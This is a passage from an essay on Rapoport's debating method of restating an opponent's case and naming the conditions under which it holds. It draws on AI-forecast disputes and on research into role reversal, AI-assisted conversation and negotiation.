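2. State the contexts in which the opponent's position may be valid.
3. State your own position, including the contexts in which it is valid.
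4. Say how the opponent's position would benefit from adopting parts of yours, ideally because each position supplies something that the other lacks.

In the third phase, Ben would write that his 10% is right only if a shortage of computing power holds research back. This makes the concession fairer, because he admits that his own view has limits, as Anna's does. Anna also learns what evidence would change his mind.

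Lisa Ede, a writing professor, complained in 1984 that the four phases "look suspiciously like" an ordinary adversarial argument. Her complaint is fair for the fourth phase, in which the writer tries to persuade the opponent. But a writer who stops after the third phase has already told the opponent the conditions under which each view holds.

### Conditions that go wrong

Some conditions are insults phrased as concessions. Someone who says "You would be right if we still lived in 1950" is only calling the opponent out of date. A critic can avoid this by wording the condition as someone who believes it would. For example, Ben can say "you would be right if chips become as cheap as you expect" instead of "you would be right if money grew on trees".

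Other conditions are impossible to judge. Both groups in the forecasting study cared about whether AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The researchers asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this by 2030. One participant, quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" because everything depended on who decided what counted as a demonstration. Another said they had already reviewed a paper claiming to show it. The answer would not have changed the median forecast in either group. Attaching a number and a date to a condition is not enough, because people may be able to count the result but not care about it. Before using a condition, both sides should describe an outcome that would count as a yes and say what they would then believe.

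A concession can also be so broad that it leaves no disagreement. This is fine if the debater has come to think that the condition holds, in which case they should say that they now agree with the opponent. But suppose Ben tells Anna, "You're right, unless something gets in the way." Anna or anyone else could accept this, whatever they expect to happen by 2028. Ben still thinks a shortage of computing power will get in the way, but he hasn't said so. He needs to name the shortage so that Anna can argue with him about it.

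## When the method helps and when to leave it out

Whether Rapoport's method is worth using depends on what you want from the argument. Experiments suggest that restating an opponent's case helps you understand it and that a little respect improves the conversation, but they give little reason to expect the opponent to change their mind. Nobody in these experiments followed the whole method, and most of the evidence concerns restatement or ordinary courtesy.

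### If you want to understand the opponent

In the 1960s conflict researchers began to study role reversal, in which each side presents the other side's position. An experiment published in 1967 by the psychologist David Johnson compared it with the usual procedure, in which negotiators present their own positions. The negotiators who reversed roles knew their opponent's position better afterward. Johnson had also predicted that they would understand their own position better, but they didn't.

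Kellerman reports in *Role Reversal in Psychodrama* that Carlson-Sabelli reviewed the research from this period in 1989 and found that people had played fantasy characters in most of the studies. She concluded that there was still too little research on role reversal between real people. This is a weakness because it is probably easier to describe a position fairly when you have nothing to lose by it.

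Understanding an opponent can also change your own mind, though imagining yourself in their place may not be the best way to do it. The Institute for Public Relations reports in a summary of research on self-persuasion that people who think up arguments against their own views can shift away from them. They may shift less if they first try to take the perspective of someone who disagrees, because their arguments then appeal to that person's values instead of their own. Taking the other perspective helps only when the two people have similar values.

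This may be a reason to follow the restatement with the region of validity. The shopkeeper can restate the supporters' case for cleaner air perfectly and remain unmoved. But when she asks what would make her support the closure, she has to think about her own trade, and may realise that she doesn't know how her customers travel.

### If you want to change the opponent's mind

Rapoport expected that an opponent who felt understood would listen, and that one who listened might reconsider. There is fairly good evidence that people can make an opponent feel understood, but much less evidence that the opponent then reconsiders.

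For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people to discuss US gun regulation online with someone who disagreed. In some conversations, the language model GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to reword their messages. A suggestion might restate the partner's main point, acknowledge that the partner could legitimately hold a different view, or make the message more polite. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

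People whose partners had this help rated the conversation higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Both people also became more willing to let their political opponents express and argue for their views. Neither changed their position on guns, but the researchers had not expected them to, since they had designed the assistant to leave the content of the messages alone. The restatements can't be credited with all of the improvement, because they made up only 30% of the accepted suggestions. The partners also didn't have to approve them.

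Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, studied how people respond to different kinds of counterargument. About 3,300 people in Britain and the United States each wrote a political position and their reasons for it, and a language model wrote a reply arguing against them. The researchers varied whether the reply relied on evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it signalled a willingness to compromise and whether it mentioned a party. Participants' answers to the reply counted as high quality if they were respectful, did not attack a party, and either clearly connected a position to a reason or showed a willingness to compromise.

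Respect raised the chance of a high-quality answer by nine percentage points, evidence by six and willingness to compromise by five. A counterargument with all three and no mention of a party had about a 47% chance of getting a high-quality answer, compared with 24% for one with none of these advantages. People also tended to answer in kind, so an offer to compromise made them more willing to compromise. Hayakawa had hoped that listening would spread by example, and this suggests that good manners do, at least to the next message. But Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found no evidence that people's political attitudes changed.

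Willingness to compromise is the closest thing in this experiment to a region of validity, but the resemblance is weak. The shopkeeper might accept a Sunday closure just to end the quarrel, without believing there are any conditions under which the supporters would be right.

People may get some of these benefits just from talking. De Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, paired Labour and Conservative voters for a ten-minute online chat about immigration or redistribution and gave them no advice on how to conduct it. The 582 participants felt more sympathy for the other party afterward, but their opinions did not change significantly. The increase in sympathy was smaller when partners' opinions were further apart. A good test of Rapoport's method would therefore compare it with ordinary conversation as well as with silence or abuse.

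No published experiment seems to have tested the region of validity alone. The closest research, cited by Younis, is on the advantage of raising an opposing argument and refuting it. Granting that the argument holds under some conditions, rather than refuting it, might have a different effect.

Researchers could test Rapoport's method by having every debater restate an opponent's case until the opponent accepts the restatement. A third of the debaters would then start criticizing the case, a third would first list points of agreement, as Dennett recommends, and a third would first say when the opponent would be right. Afterwards, the researchers could ask the opponents whether they had changed their minds and whether they could name any evidence that would change them. Rapoport's method might lead more opponents to name such evidence even if it changed few minds.

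### If you want to reach an agreement

Johnson's experiment points to a risk in using role reversal in negotiations. When the two sides' positions were incompatible, it made people feel less well understood by their opponent, even though the opponent actually understood them better. When the positions were compatible, it made people feel better understood.

A negotiation textbook excerpted on the language-learning site Tingclass concludes more broadly from the classic studies that role reversal can bring positions together if they are fundamentally compatible, but may sharpen the sense of difference if they are not. Johnson's result supports the caution about incompatible positions, but it concerns whether people felt understood, and someone can feel misunderstood without thinking the positions have moved further apart.

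The result is a problem for Rapoport's test because, if feeling understood depends partly on whether the two positions are compatible, an opponent may reject an accurate restatement. An opponent who can't point to an error in the restatement may be objecting to the disagreement itself.

Compatible positions can look incompatible. If the supporters want a quiet street in the afternoon and the shopkeeper needs deliveries in the morning, a good restatement from each side shows that both can have what they want. But if the supporters want no cars at any hour and the shopkeeper wants customers to drive to her door all day, restating the positions only shows that one side will have to give something up.

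Muney and Deutsch (1968) also tested role reversal in an experiment, reported in *The effects of role-reversal during the discussion of opposing viewpoints*. Druckman and Rozelle (1975), in *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position*, cite this experiment as evidence that the nature of the issue influences compromise and attitude change. Other conflict researchers have cited it, together with Johnson's, as evidence that role reversal can endanger an agreement by revealing too much about what each side wants.

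Johnson reviewed the research on role reversal in 1971, when systematic work on it had only recently begun. Studies from that period suggest that the success of role reversal depends on the issue and the situation. In 1983 the negotiation scholar Weiss-Wik was more pessimistic. He thought the results were a reason to avoid it in negotiations, or at least to use it cautiously. He suggested that it might work best on illusory conflicts, but added that there would then be nothing left to negotiate. This seems too harsh, because people often can't tell whether a conflict is illusory until they have understood each other, and it is worth finding out before they start trading concessions.

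Negotiators can also make agreement more likely by crediting the other side with prompting a concession. Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008), in *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, had 39 students who supported legalising marijuana negotiate with someone who pretended to oppose it. After five minutes, the opponent offered a compromise that the student had just rated as "somewhat attractive". Nineteen students heard that the offer was a response to what they had said, and the other 20 heard that the opponent had prepared it beforehand.

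The groups were small. Of the students who received credit for the offer, 12 (63%) accepted it, compared with 8 (40%) of the others. Those who received credit found the offer no more attractive, but they liked the other person more. Ward and colleagues think this liking helped produce the agreement. However, they measured it only after the students had decided, and people may also warm to someone whose offer they have just accepted.

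The experiment comes closer to testing Dennett's third rule, which is to mention what you have learned from the other person, than to testing any part of Rapoport's procedure. The experiment's acknowledgement was also a lie. In a real negotiation, it would be better to give such credit only when the other side's argument really has changed your offer.

### If you are writing for onlookers

Rapoport did not count an argument addressed to onlookers as a debate, but most published arguments about AI are of this kind. An essayist who criticises a forecast of superintelligence mostly wants to reach undecided readers, and the forecaster may never reply.

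Readers can gain a lot from a fair restatement. Muehlhauser, who often has to form a quick impression of an unfamiliar dispute, found Chalmers's writings on consciousness a more efficient way to learn than Dennett's, although his own views were much closer to Dennett's. But he also thought that in many cases the rule may not be worth the effort. If a writer spends five hours on a restatement that saves each of a thousand readers five minutes, the readers save about 83 hours in total, but the writer still loses five. The writer can't count on a better reputation in return, since the onlookers in Younis's experiments gave no extra credit for a fair restatement.

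An audience can also change the reasons for presenting the other side. Druckman and Rozelle told 196 students that they would soon debate a religious question, and asked them to defend a position opposed to their own. Refusing would hurt their chances of winning. On average, students who expected someone to watch and evaluate them were willing to move 63% of the way to the opposing position, compared with 49% for those who expected to debate in private. But the students who expected to be watched also saw the debate more as a contest to win and less as a problem to solve. So an author who presents the other side well in public may just be trying to win.

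In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper*, Marshall Wood pointed out a further difficulty for people who negotiate for a nation. They have to answer to a constituency, and some of its members will criticise every move they make. Company executives and heads of campaigns have the same difficulty. If an executive says, "Our critics would be right to demand a pause if our safety tests didn't work," the headline may leave out the condition.

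For these reasons it often makes sense to follow the method in private before publishing. The opponent can correct the restatement, and the two can look together for a condition under which the opponent is right. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, a laboratory study, supports doing this aloud. The published article can then be much shorter. A paragraph of restatement and a sentence on when the opponent would be right give readers most of what they need, and readers can use the sentence to decide what evidence to look for.

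### If the other side is hostile or has more power

Wood also objected that Rapoport assumed both sides have similar minds and want to resolve the conflict. Wood thought neither was true of the United States and the Soviet Union.

Wood's second point is less of a problem for the procedure, because you can restate the case of someone whose mind works very differently from yours and say when they would be right. The assumption of similarity might mislead you about their motives, but they can correct you. The first point is harder to answer, because someone who benefits from the conflict can reject every restatement to block the debate.

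Wood's complaint that Rapoport broke his own precepts is a weaker objection to the method, because a rule can be good even if its author fails to follow it. But the complaint suggests that the method is hard to follow, and Dennett also admitted that he struggled to follow his own version of the rules.

Rapoport came to accept a large exception to his own method. "Just as every proposition has a circumscribed region of validity," he wrote in a 1968 paper, "so does every method." He had once thought of the Cold War as largely a problem of communication that people of good will on both sides could work on. In that paper, written during the Vietnam War, he concluded that the approach was mostly irrelevant to opposing the war, because it was impossible to communicate in this way with a state bent on waging it.

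Phyllis Lassner, a professor of women's studies, raised a different problem in 1990. She wrote that arguments based on Rogers's principles could inhibit women as much as any other kind, particularly women who had learned to think of themselves as unworthy opponents. One of her students hated the approach because "women have a right to be angry". Others doubted that an opponent of gay rights or abortion could hide their revulsion well enough for empathy to develop. Lassner and her students especially disliked one textbook's advice to describe both positions in neutral language, which they thought repeated a history of suppressing women's feelings. Catherine Lamb, an English professor, agreed the following year, writing that this kind of argument had "always felt too much like giving in".

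Part of this objection applies to the textbooks more than to Rapoport. His procedure doesn't require anyone to describe their own position neutrally, and a debater who has met both obligations can present their own case as angrily as they like. A debater can also say when an opponent would be right without giving in, since they can then argue that the condition is false.

Following the rules is sometimes riskier for one side than for the other. Imagine a gay man arguing with someone who thinks he should not be allowed to teach. The opponent can restate the man's case at no risk to himself, but the man has to state conditions under which he ought to lose his job, and an onlooker might take that as an admission that the question is open. He has good reason to refuse. If he wants to know what his opponent thinks, he can restate the opponent's case and leave out the region of validity.

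Richard Young, who co-wrote the 1970 textbook, also observed that people need the method most when they are most hostile to each other, which is when they are least willing to use it. In 1992 he suggested that a mediator might be the most promising solution. Rogers had already proposed in 1951 that a neutral third party could sometimes present one side's understanding of the other. The mediator might, for example, restate each side's case to the people who hold it until they accept the restatement, and then take it to their opponents. Neither side has to praise the other or be the first to concede anything. Lamb had also turned to mediation, and had her students practise in threes, two as the parties to a dispute and one as the mediator.

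### A checklist

Use the full method if:

- you want to find out what the disagreement depends on;
- the opponent is willing to answer you and to follow the same rules;
- you have time for several attempts at the restatement;
- you can both afford to say when the other would be right.

Use restatement alone if:

- you mainly want to understand the opponent or check that you have understood them;
- you can't find a condition that is plausible, checkable and free of insult;
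- stating a condition would put your own rights or safety up for debate;
- you are negotiating and suspect a misunderstanding, but don't yet want to reveal what you would accept.

Use neither if:

- you are pointing out a simple error that anyone can check;
- someone will come to harm while you are working on the restatement;
- the opponent keeps rejecting your restatements without saying what is wrong with them;
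- your job is to argue for one side, as a defence lawyer's is in a criminal trial.

If you are too angry to start but still want to settle the dispute, a mediator is worth trying before you give up on the method.
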